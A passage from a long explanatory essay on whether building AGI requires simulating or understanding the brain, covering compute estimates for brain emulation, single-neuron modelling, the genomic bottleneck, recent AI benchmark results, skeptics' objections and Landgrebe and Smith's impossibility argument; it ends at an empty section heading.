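The number of synapses is calculated from about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The spike rate is lower than many earlier estimates assumed, partly because spikes use a lot of energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Averages measured with electrodes may also be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

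The last factor is the least certain. In the simplest model, a spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount equal to the synapse's strength, so simulating it takes one addition. In reality, the effect rises and fades over milliseconds. Simulating that takes 40 FLOP by one published estimate, and Carlsmith used 100 to leave room for other complications.

This covers only synapses, but a neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or not. If each neuron applied one simple operation 100 times a second, that would add 10¹³ FLOP/s. If a computer instead solved the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard description of the ion channels behind a spike, each neuron would need about 1.2 million FLOP/s and the brain about 10¹⁷. For learning, Carlsmith allowed another 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, partly because the method that trains most artificial networks only roughly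 doubles or triples the computation needed to run them. The estimates for synapses, firing and learning all cover about the same range, so at this level of rounding the total stays at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. A machine at Los Alamos passed 10¹⁵ in May 2008. So if his central guess is right, computers have been fast enough for years but have lacked the software, which he says may be very hard to create. A real system would also need enough memory and fast internal links. Training it would take far more computation than running it, so forecasters who use his figure add a separate estimate for training.

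Carlsmith acknowledges that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. More recent work by Zanichelli and colleagues gives his estimate some support. They allow 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s for a simple mouse neuron. If human neurons need the same, 86 billion of them would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, near the top of Carlsmith's range. But both estimates assume that fairly simple neurons are good enough, so both could be wrong for the same reason.

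### Discoveries that would change the estimate

Because the estimate is a product of separate factors, it is fairly easy to see what a given discovery would do to it.

| Discovery | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons fire 10 times a second on average | Spike rate | The top of the range rises to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses do important work between spikes | The computer must update every synapse perhaps 1,000 times a second | The range becomes 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ |
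| Each synapse stores memories in several interacting variables | FLOP per arriving spike | Perhaps 2 to 30 times the cost of a synapse with one stored value |
| Dendrites do as much computing as a deep network | FLOP per neuron | About 2 × 10²¹ |
| Only average firing rates matter, not the timing of each spike | FLOP per arriving spike | The range moves down |

The first discovery is unlikely, since Lennie's energy calculation would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Some direct evidence suggests that dendrites do much more than the simple models allow, and Carlsmith considers this possibility the largest uncertainty about what determines whether a neuron fires.

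### One neuron as a deep network

That evidence comes from a 2021 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues. Carlsmith discusses an earlier draft of it. The researchers used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type of neuron in the cortex. They fed random signals into its synapses and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. The network they used to do this accurately had seven layers, each 128 units wide, and explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage.

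Most of the difficulty came from one kind of receptor, NMDA, which responds more strongly when the membrane around it is already excited. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* illustrates how, with these receptors, two signals that arrive close together can make a model neuron fire. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to imitate the neuron.

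Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Running a copy for every neuron in a human brain would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of his main range. Human neurons may need even more. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size predict models of human cells less accurately than models of rat cells, and attributes this to the human cells' larger, more branched dendrites and stronger NMDA effects.

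There are several reasons not to take 2 × 10²¹ as the brain's requirement. Beniaguev and colleagues say themselves that a much smaller network might do the same job. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that their accuracy had almost stopped improving by four layers. (Fewer layers don't always make a smaller network, however. The four-layer version trained for that paper has 31 million adjustable values, compared with 9.2 million in the original, mainly because it works in finer time steps.)

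The network was also imitating another computer model, which may be too simple or too complicated. It needed much less computation than that model, and ran about 2,000 times faster in one of the team's tests. So the study is also an example of a model that leaves out most of a neuron's biophysics and still predicts its output.

Carlsmith's best objection is that a system may take a powerful computer to predict without being able to do what that computer does. Meteorologists use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, for example, even though a hurricane can't be used as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would avoid this problem, in which researchers would try to teach a real cortical neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the higher figure. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, who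 advised Carlsmith, was very skeptical that a single neuron could do it.

### Glia, neuromodulators and molecular memory

Other arguments for more detail concern parts of the brain that the simple estimate leaves out. Glia, which are about as numerous as neurons, can influence behaviour, though biologists long thought that they mostly did maintenance. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes add up evidence that the fish's efforts are failing, and then make it change its behaviour. Human astrocytes are about three times as wide as those of rodents and have ten times as many main branches, so some researchers suspect that they contribute to human intelligence.

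Neuromodulators also matter, since they can change how a circuit responds to the same input. Carlsmith accepts that mechanisms like these may be important but doubts that modeling them would require much more computation. Most of them are slower, less precisely targeted or less frequent than signaling at ordinary synapses. A nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide, and the packet's contents then reach many cells at once. One review he cites calls peptides "public announcements". Tracking one signal sent to a million neurons takes much less computation than tracking a million separate signals.

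Part of this argument looks weaker than it did in 2020, because Randi and colleagues later found that some of the worm's neuropeptides can act in less than a second. That is still slower than a typical synapse, but describing neuropeptides as "slow" was too general.

The argument also covers only computing power. A mechanism that takes almost no computing power to simulate can still ruin an emulation if nobody knows it is there, as the worm's neuropeptides did for models built from its wiring alone. Glia and neuromodulators are therefore a bigger problem for people who want to copy a brain than one would expect from the FLOP/s figures.

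Neurons could also have molecular memory, storing some of what the brain has learned in features such as their ion channels and gene activity, as well as in the strengths of their synapses. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who ran the microprocessor experiment, both told Carlsmith they were open to this possibility. Jonas had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much a neuron can store, and Kording suggested that the brain might tune its ion channels as well as its synapses.

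If they are right, a scan of the wiring could miss much of what a person knows, which would be a serious problem for uploading. The computing power needed might not rise much. One estimate that Carlsmith cites puts the chemistry inside a neuron at about a million computations a second, or 10¹⁷ for the whole brain, which is again the top of his range. But if the brain learns by adjusting its many ion channels, simulating it could take much more computing power.

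### Noise, drugs and cell loss

The case for less detail starts with how unreliable the brain's parts are. When a spike reaches a release site at a synapse, the chance that the site releases any transmitter ranges from below 10% to above 90% across sites. In a large simulation by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, changing one spike among millions reorganised the whole network's firing within half a second. Real brains keep working despite random disturbances of this size. Thinking therefore seems unlikely to depend on the exact time of every spike, let alone the position of every molecule.

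Sandberg and Bostrom point out that if the errors in a brain emulation are smaller than the brain's own noise, nobody could distinguish the emulation's behaviour from something the original brain might have done.

There are exceptions. Barn owls locate sounds using spikes timed to within a fraction of a millisecond, and stimulating one neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might control the randomness of its synapses in complicated ways. Some experts Carlsmith cites think noise may set an upper limit on the computation required, but he was not sure how to find that limit and did not try.

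The effects of drugs and brain damage also suggest that the brain can work without exact chemical concentrations or every single cell. Someone who has drunk two cups of coffee can still hold a conversation and add up a bill, even though the caffeine has blocked receptors all over their brain. People with Parkinson's disease have usually lost a large share of the dopamine-producing cells in one brain region before anyone notices a problem with their movement.

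But a ten-thousandth of a gram of LSD can transform a person's perception for hours, so the brain is much more sensitive to some chemical changes than to others. Evidence of robustness is also better support for approximating parts of a model than for omitting them. If the brain copes with a 20% change in some quantity, a modeller doesn't need the exact value but may still need to include the quantity.

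Neurons also have to stay alive. They make proteins, repair their membranes and turn sugar into energy, much as liver cells do, and they carry the genetic instructions that built the brain from an embryo. A computer is built in a factory and has a power supply, so its processors don't have to do these jobs. Carlsmith's rule is that a process inside a cell matters for the brain's abilities only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others. Much of the cell's machinery probably has no such effect most of the time.

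Upkeep and thinking are hard to separate in the brain because the same molecule can serve both. Calcium, for instance, does many jobs in cells throughout the body, and in neurons it also triggers the release of neurotransmitter and helps to change the strength of synapses. Biologists therefore have to find out what each molecule does before they can dismiss it as housekeeping.

### Matching a neuron and matching its job

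Software that imitates an old games console reproduces what the processor does to the data but ignores the voltages in its transistors. It may be possible to simulate one of the locust's neurons in the same way. The neuron helps the insect jump out of the way of approaching objects, and researchers think the complicated electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body amounts to taking logarithms, adding and multiplying. If so, a program could do the neuron's job in a line or two. But a program that predicted the neuron's response to every possible input, including ones no locust ever meets, might have to be enormous.

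Matching a neuron's every response is a stricter test than matching what the brain uses the neuron for, because it covers inputs that may never occur and counts differences in output that the rest of the brain may ignore.

Earlier studies of pyramidal cells suggest that the inputs and outputs both matter. Beniaguev and colleagues used random inputs. When another team gave a model of a similar cell inputs that resembled those in a living brain, a much simpler formula, which adds the inputs and applies one nonlinear function to the total, predicted its voltage with more than 90% accuracy. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes work from 2003 in which a network of just two layers could predict a pyramidal neuron's output, but such early studies tried to match the neuron's average firing rate, not the time of each spike. The cells and methods differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests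 that much of the seven-layer network's complexity comes from the standard it had to meet.

A high but imperfect score on a strict test can also be misleading. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus told Carlsmith he worried that a model of the retina could predict nearly all of the retina's spikes and still miss the few that signal a tiger in the bushes.

Using the easier test requires knowing what the neuron is for. Eve Marder, who has studied the crab's stomach circuit for decades, told Carlsmith that it is so hard to tell which details matter because nobody knows what the circuits in most of the brain are doing. The science writer John Horgan likewise complains in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* that modellers "don't know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out".

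The question was still open seventeen years after the Oxford roadmap, when Zanichelli and colleagues listed gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), specific proteins, glia and neuromodulators among the details that might be needed. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested settling it by building the most detailed model possible of a small system, then removing details until its behaviour changes. Zanichelli and colleagues' plan for complete datasets from worms, flies and fish would make a similar experiment possible, but nobody has yet done one for a whole nervous system.

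Experts' views depend a good deal on where they put the burden of proof. Carlsmith noticed that some start with a simple model and ask for evidence that it needs more detail, while others start with the full biology and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. The second approach makes sense for someone trying to copy a brain, because any detail they drop without understanding it might matter. An engineer who starts from a task, such as translating a sentence or proving a theorem, can check directly whether a simple unit is good enough.

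## Does the difficulty of simulating a brain carry over to building intelligence?

An engineer can ignore most of the biology only if a machine made of simple units can do everything AGI has to do and people can find the right arrangement of those units. The third premise denies this by saying that AGI requires copying or understanding the brain, or something equally intricate. People often defend it by pointing out how intricate the brain is. *Why Brains Beat AI*, an essay whose writer claims no expertise in AI engineering, is a typical example. It notes that an introductory neuroscience textbook describes hundreds of mechanisms, while AI mostly uses one, the connection between neurons. If intelligence also depends on the others, progress in AI may stall.

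### Birds and planes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity and mysteriousness are almost no evidence that AGI is hard to build. He thinks the brain would look that way even if AGI were easy to build, because evolution produces complicated designs whether or not simple ones would work.

Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise. When someone learns a fact, their odds that AGI is hard should change like this:

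new odds = old odds × P(fact if AGI is hard) ÷ P(fact if AGI is easy)

Suppose, for illustration, that the brain had a 99% chance of being complex and mysterious if AGI is hard, and a 95% chance if AGI is easy. Learning that the brain is complex and mysterious then raises the odds that AGI is hard by a factor of about 1.04, so someone who started at 50% should end up at about 51%. Anyone who treats the brain's complexity as strong evidence has to explain why the 95% figure should be much lower.

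Kokotajlo gives several reasons to think it is high. A brain ten times the size would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder, so evolution favours tricks that get more out of fewer neurons. An animal can't spend ten times as long learning, because a predator would probably eat it first, so it helps to be born with instincts. Evolution can find these tricks with little extra search, because it already tests millions of individuals over millions of generations. A clever animal with no built-in drives might never reproduce. Much of the brain's inherited structure may therefore exist to give the animal the right goals and add little to its intelligence. An AI company has other options, such as building a bigger data centre and collecting more data.

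Kokotajlo's main example is flight. In the 1890s a skeptic could have pointed out that nobody knew how birds soared without flapping or kept their balance, and that no machine could grow feathers or respond to tiny eddies of air. Much of this was important to birds, but aeroplanes didn't need most of it. Kokotajlo guessed that the main obstacle had been engine power relative to weight. He then had a research assistant collect figures for historical engines, which showed that powered flight arrived about when engines caught up with bird muscle on this measure. In his analogy, network size and training time correspond to engine power.

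*Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* draws a different lesson from the same history. The Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, helped develop simple models of lift, and tested them in wind tunnels. Kokotajlo thinks such insights determined who flew first, while engines determined the decade. Even if he underrates the insights, the Wrights needed to understand how a wing produces lift, which requires far less knowledge than understanding how a bird works. By analogy, AGI would require a few principles of learning or reasoning, which people might find with or without neuroscience.

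Flight is only one case, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence. He would like a survey of other attempts to build things that nature had already produced. Robin Hanson gives the example of the cochlear implant, which lets many deaf people follow speech without simulating the cells of the inner ear, although it relies on a living brain to interpret the signal. By contrast, nobody has built a machine that does the immune system's whole job.

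Kokotajlo's argument removes a bad reason for thinking AGI is hard, but it only slightly supports the idea that AGI is easy. He says a better objection would cite a property of the brain and show both that AGI probably needs it and that researchers won't work out how to provide it soon after their networks are as large and as well trained as a brain. *Why Brains Beat AI* shows neither for dendrites. Its point that the brain keeps rewiring itself comes closer, because an AI system would need to learn on the job to do many kinds of work.

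### Running a learning rule without understanding its results

Steven Byrnes (2020), in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, accepts more of the biologists' case. He suspects that the brain does some useful things in ways that people will never be able to explain in practice, because evolution exploits any side effect that helps. His example is an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson produced in 1996 with an evolutionary algorithm. The circuit had only 37 logic gates, apparently too few for its task. It used electrical quirks in its chip and ran differently on other, supposedly identical chips.

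But a circuit's job can be much simpler than its mechanism, as the locust's escape neuron suggests. Byrnes thinks people can write ordinary code to do any useful job that a brain circuit does. For example, a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code, even though researchers still can't fully explain the crab's stomach circuit.

Much of an adult brain's detailed wiring comes from experience, so an engineer who knew the brain's learning rule, and what kind of network to run it on, could let training produce the rest. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes compares understanding the brain well enough to build AGI with knowing how to train a ConvNet, a type of network used to recognise images. A programmer can train one to recognise cats without knowing what most of its millions of weights contribute.

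Byrnes therefore expects that finding the main principles of human intelligence will be far easier than fully understanding a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. A given detail of the worm's neurons might be an accident or might help the worm survive something that happens once every five generations, and a biologist would struggle to tell which. Human intelligence is a more definite target, because researchers can list abilities such as holding a conversation or inventing a tool and check whether a machine has them.

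AI researchers have already found one learning rule that works, without waiting for neuroscience to explain how brains learn. In a large network, it is hard to know how any single connection should change, because its effect on behaviour depends on all the connections after it. This is called the credit assignment problem. *Frozen algorithms* (2021) reports that neuroscientists have discovered many ways in which synapses change but still can't connect them to how animals learn. Artificial networks use backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the network's output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error.

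The brain probably doesn't learn by backpropagation. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 essay, lists features of backpropagation that have no obvious counterpart in the brain, including separate forward and backward phases and coordinated updates across many layers. Engineers have solved credit assignment for their machines before neuroscientists have found out how the brain does it. This is evidence against the claim that we must understand the brain before we can build advanced AI.

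The stomach rhythm example favors Byrnes's argument, though, because that circuit's job can be described in a sentence, while nobody can describe as precisely what the cortex does when it learns. Byrnes is also less confident about instincts, which he places mainly in the brainstem and hypothalamus. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in another 499, with no neat explanation for its form. He calls his expectation of AGI within a few decades a gut feeling, and acknowledges that neuroscientists who know far more than he does think understanding the brain will take centuries. He thinks they may be right about the larger task of explaining every calculation in the brain.

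### How much design the genome can hold

Kurzweil argued that the brain's inherited design can't contain more information than the genome does. Counting every letter of the genome allows for more design than he did, but still far too little to list the brain's connections. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives the human genome about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, so it takes two bits to record. A list of the brain's wiring would have to identify the target of every synapse, and picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes about 36 bits (log₂ of 86 billion). With 10¹⁴ synapses:

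genome: 3.2 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 6.4 × 10⁹ bits, or 800 megabytes

wiring: 10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

The list is more than half a million times longer than the genome, and it leaves out the strengths of the synapses. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that specifying the wiring of the cortex alone would take roughly 100,000 to a million times as much information as the genome contains.

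The genome must therefore supply general rules for growing a brain, and experience must supply much of the rest. These rules can be short, such as Shuvaev and colleagues' example "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which is enough to wire a grid of any size. The layers of the cortex also repeat fairly regularly, as *How hard is implementing intelligence?* (2018) points out, so evolution could reuse one set of instructions many times.

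The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, unlike the human genome, has room to specify each connection between neurons separately. It can hold about 200 million bits, and a full table of which of the worm's 302 neurons connect to which needs only about 91,000 (302²). This makes Byrnes's prediction about worms less strange, because a nervous system built from separate instructions may have few general principles to find.

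The calculation counts against the third premise because it means a designer doesn't have to supply most of the intricacy in a brain's wiring. A much shorter set of rules, combined with growth and learning, can produce it. But 800 megabytes could still hold an enormous amount of design, and there are three good replies in defense of the premise.

#### Innate structure

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that animals owe most of their behaviour to their genes and relatively little to clever learning. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. Children also can't be learning the way most image-recognition networks did, from labelled examples. One system that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than ten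 million of them. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get that many answers.

Zador argues that animals learn quickly because evolution has compressed the results of past selection into rules for wiring the brain. He calls the mismatch between the small genome and the huge wiring diagram the "genomic bottleneck". If he is right, a general learning rule running on a blank network lacks most of what makes animals competent.

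He and Shuvaev's team later tested the idea with artificial networks. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and a much smaller network, the "genome", to generate those weights. Given the labels of any two neurons, the genome network predicted how strongly they should connect. The team alternated between training the large network on the digits and fitting the small one to the resulting weights.

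A genome network with about 2,000 adjustable values generated a digit recogniser with 322 times as many, which scored 94% before any training of its own. A fully trained network scored about 98%. With 1,038-fold compression, the score before training was still 79%. On a harder test using colour photographs of things like cats and aeroplanes, 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training.

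So a small genome can carry a lot of innate ability, as Zador says. The experiments gave less support to the idea that it makes animals learn faster. The generated networks started ahead but improved at the same rate as networks that started from scratch. When the team reused the digit genome for pictures of clothing, the network learned slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. Reusing only the early layers of the photograph network helped it learn to read house numbers, so some inherited structure carried over to a new task. The compression ratios in these experiments were all far below the half-million or more that a human brain would require.

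*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports that networks generated this way did as well as directly trained ones on two small tasks, despite having much simpler weights. The results suggest that a network can be complicated even when its task isn't difficult. An engineer can't work out how much structure intelligence needs just by measuring the structure in a working brain.

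#### The cell that reads the genome

A second reply is that a genome does nothing by itself. *Coenzyme Autocatalytic Network on the Surface of Oil Microspheres*, a 2009 paper about the origin of life, compares the genetic code to a recipe book. A recipe can call for a cup of flour without explaining what flour is, and genes likewise rely on a cell that already has the machinery to use them. They also rely on physics, which folds their proteins without further instructions. An engineer who wanted the same design in software would have to replace both the cell and the physics.

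However, the genome also encodes most of the cell's machinery, so counting the machinery separately would count much of the information twice. As for the rest, in information theory, translating a description from one language into another adds at most a fixed amount, the length of an interpreter. Nobody knows how long an interpreter for genomes would be, but liver and skin cells need most of the same machinery, so little of its complexity is likely to be specific to intelligence. The objection about cell machinery is a strong argument against trying to build AGI by reading the genome, but hardly anyone proposes doing that.

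#### The cost of evolution's search

The third reply is the most serious, because a short design can still be very hard to find. Even tiny programs can be hard to analyze. Byrnes noted in 2020 that mathematicians still couldn't tell which of the simplest possible computers with only five internal states would eventually stop and which would run forever. A group of researchers and amateurs settled the question in 2024, after decades of work. Eight hundred megabytes allows far more possible designs than anyone could search blindly.

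Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the brain's design, and each trial lasted a whole lifetime. According to *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023), researchers have not managed to use a similar process to discover powerful network designs systematically. Kokotajlo agrees that evolution put a lot of "special sauce" into humans, and says the biggest uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive is how much of it AI needs.

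The history of evolution doesn't settle how hard the search is. As *How hard is implementing intelligence?* explains, people would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved even if that almost never happens, so their existence is poor evidence that it was easy. Octopuses, crows and dolphins are better evidence, because they developed sophisticated behaviour separately from apes. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees also lived only about six million years ago, so the later steps, at least, may have been fairly easy once a good mammal brain existed.

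Engineers also search for intelligence differently than evolution did. They use backpropagation to calculate which way to change every weight, whereas mutations arise without that guidance and selection acts on them afterward. Engineers can also start from a huge written record of what people have already learned. The results so far are the best evidence of how much this helps.

### What AI systems have achieved

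FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians write the problems so that a computer can check the answers, and the hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI system solved about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, and later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, but guessing can't explain such a high score.

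ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with unfamiliar situations, using small games whose rules and goals the player must work out by trying things. People can solve all of them. In March 2026 the best AI score was about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7% with its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This is the fairest figure to compare with other companies' models. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available.

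METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a system succeeds on half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, from 2023, at about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, METR had put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is as far as its tasks can reliably measure.

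The companies behind these systems trained large networks of simple units, mostly on text and on problems whose answers a program could check. None of them had a working emulation of a brain or a scientific account of how the brain thinks. AlphaFold had already shown that training could replace simulation for one problem in biology, but these results cover a far wider range of intellectual tasks.

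Neuroscience contributed to these systems, since the idea of an artificial neuron came from biology. Their training text also came from human brains, so they have in a sense copied what brains produce. But the third premise is about copying or understanding the brain itself. If a machine can acquire much of human competence from what people have written, its builders don't need to know how the writers' neurons worked. Copying text may limit what a machine can learn, though, and most of the remaining objections concern abilities that people acquire in other ways.

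### What skeptics say is missing

#### Learning from little data

A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of 12, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. The most advanced language models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as many. A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in less than a year, but the AI system AlphaStar needed about 18 years of human games and then 13,300 years of playing against itself to reach the top rank.

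According to the essay, most of this gap comes from unfair comparisons. Much of what looks like fast learning in people is knowledge they already had. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent more than a decade learning how objects and people move. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game with familiar cues disguised, such as those that distinguish objects from background. Players took more than 20 minutes, compared with less than two for the undisguised game, and many of them moved almost at random.

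The brain is also bigger, with around 150 trillion synapses. That is perhaps 15 times the rumoured number of weights in Claude Mythos, if one weight is equivalent to one synapse. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance. Systems can also learn from less data by practising with a learned model of their environment. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. After the equivalent of two hours' play, its typical score across a set of Atari games was above the human baseline, though it still did badly on games that required long exploration before any reward.

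Byrnes disputes this explanation in the comments. He says that no known general-purpose learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, companies would have used it instead of gathering enormous amounts of driving data. He also points out that people who have been blind from birth, or are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't depend on the missing senses. Since most sensory data is visual, having a lot of sensory data can't be the main reason people learn from so few words.

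The essay's author agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, so the dispute is partly about how much those ideas will differ from current ones. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) is more skeptical about recent progress, attributing most of it to more and better data and finding little clear improvement in how much models learn from each example. This objection passes Kokotajlo's first test fairly well, because some jobs, such as running a company through a crisis, don't offer thousands of practice attempts. It is much less clear whether the objection passes his second test.

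#### Learning on the job

A person keeps learning throughout life, but most AI models' weights stop changing when training ends. Within a session, a model can still often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example, or a new programming tool after reading its instructions. It loses this knowledge when the session ends unless other software saves it as notes.

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest how much such software can help, since the second harness mainly changed how the system handled its earlier observations. But those games are short, and nobody has shown that notes can replace ten years of experience in an office, which teaches people many things they would struggle to write down. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that full continual learning will probably need both a model of the world that the system can plan with and a way to turn recent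 experience into lasting changes in its weights. Researchers have tried parts of this in games, but not in a system with the breadth of a language model.

#### Reliability

METR's headline figure is the length of task that a system finishes half the time. An employee who failed half of their day-long assignments would need constant supervision, and the tasks a system can finish 99% of the time are necessarily shorter. The brain may well have mechanisms that AI lacks for noticing and correcting its own mistakes. However, the rising time horizons are also evidence of better reliability, because a long task usually fails if the system makes a serious error at any step and doesn't recover. To finish a task with 100 such steps half the time, a system needs about a 99.3% chance of getting through each one. Current systems do make too many mistakes, as skeptics say, but nothing in the trend suggests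 that fixing this requires simulating a brain.

#### Physical skill

In 2019 Zador wrote that nobody could make a machine that builds nests, stalks prey or loads a dishwasher. Companies have since shown robots loading dishwashers, usually under favourable conditions, and Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver. But no robot comes close to the general competence of a mouse, which can find food, escape cats and raise young in a place it has never seen.

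Hardware may explain some of the shortfall. A robot or car often has to react too quickly to rely on a distant data centre, so its main network must fit on board. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion weights in a compact format. If a weight is roughly comparable to a synapse, a network of that size is several thousand times smaller than the driver's brain. Better chips would allow larger networks, but they wouldn't supply the data about touch and force that a robot needs.

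AGI defined by cognitive tasks doesn't strictly require the ability to do physical work. Still, a system that could plan a kitchen renovation but not fit a tap would have an important limitation, and skeptics have a stronger case if they include physical work in the definition.

### What remains of the third premise

Zador's claims from 2019 are a fair test of the skeptics' record because he made them just before language models improved dramatically. He wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. This was a reasonable description of 2019, but systems now write fluently and solve research problems in mathematics. He also doubted that scaling up the methods of the time would be enough to match even a mouse or a spider, and that doubt has held up much better for physical skill.

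Zador expected that once AI reached the level of a mouse, human intelligence might be only a small step away. Instead, AI has advanced far in mathematics and programming before matching the mouse. This fits better with the view of Hans Moravec, whom Zador quotes. Moravec thought abstract reasoning was a recent and fairly easy trick, and that seeing and moving were the hard part because they had evolved over such a long time.

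The strict version of the third premise, Allen and Greaves's claim that advanced software requires a prior scientific understanding of human cognition, has held up worst. Systems built without that understanding have reached research mathematics, which they should not have done if advanced reasoning depended on it. Allen and Greaves were writing about machines beyond human ability, which arguably still don't exist across the board, so one could say that their claim hasn't yet been disproved.

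The looser version allows for "something equally intricate", and today's largest networks may qualify. They have an enormous number of weights, and nobody can explain what most of them do. Their builders wrote a comparatively short training program, which produced this intricacy without their having to design it, much as the genome and experience produce a brain's. If this counts as building something equally intricate, the premise may be true, but it no longer gives a reason to think AGI is far off.

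A skeptic can still defend a narrower premise, that AGI needs at least one ability that depends on something the brain has and AI researchers won't find soon. The best candidate is learning quickly and continually from experience. Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, both think that current methods lack something fundamental for this kind of learning. Bouchard concludes that AGI isn't close, because nobody knows how to fill the gap. Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to be simple enough that a single gaming graphics card could train an AGI. They disagree about how hard it will be to find a learning method. The failure to simulate a worm or a mouse does little to settle this, because researchers could copy an animal's brain faithfully, including its learning method, and still not know what that method is.

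## Could the mind be impossible to compute?

Some writers think that no computer program could ever match human intelligence, and that the search for a better learning method will therefore fail. If they are right, it doesn't matter how fast brain science or AI is moving.

A claim of this kind may be about whether a machine could be conscious, whether it could have goals of its own, or which tasks it could do. Only a limit on which tasks a machine could do would rule out AGI as defined here.

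### Landgrebe and Smith's premises

The most detailed case for impossibility is a book by Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In condensed form, the argument that Landgrebe and Smith make in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) is:

1. AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer that is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
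3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.

Conclusion: AGI is impossible.

They mean this very broadly. In their view, nobody will ever build a machine with even the general cognitive performance of a crow.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense. A complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts keep changing how they affect one another, and its range of possible states changes. All organisms are complex in this sense, and so is turbulent water. A mechanical clock may be complicated, but they call it a "logic system" because its behaviour follows from equations that an engineer can write down.

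Landgrebe and Smith mean "impossible" strictly too. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and to a program that could tell whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this second problem, which is called the halting problem.

Premise 2 is the strict form of the claim that AGI requires copying the brain, and the success of AI systems built without copying a brain counts against it. If a functional replacement can do what the brain does, AGI doesn't require the model that premise 4 rules out. The book rejects such alternatives in separate chapters, but its conclusion depends on that rejection as much as on the mathematics.

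In the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the core argument and add a chapter on the limits of physics. According to their web page for the book, they also apply the argument to large language models and discuss practical intelligence, which is knowing how to do something rather than knowing facts about it.

### Rapaport's reply

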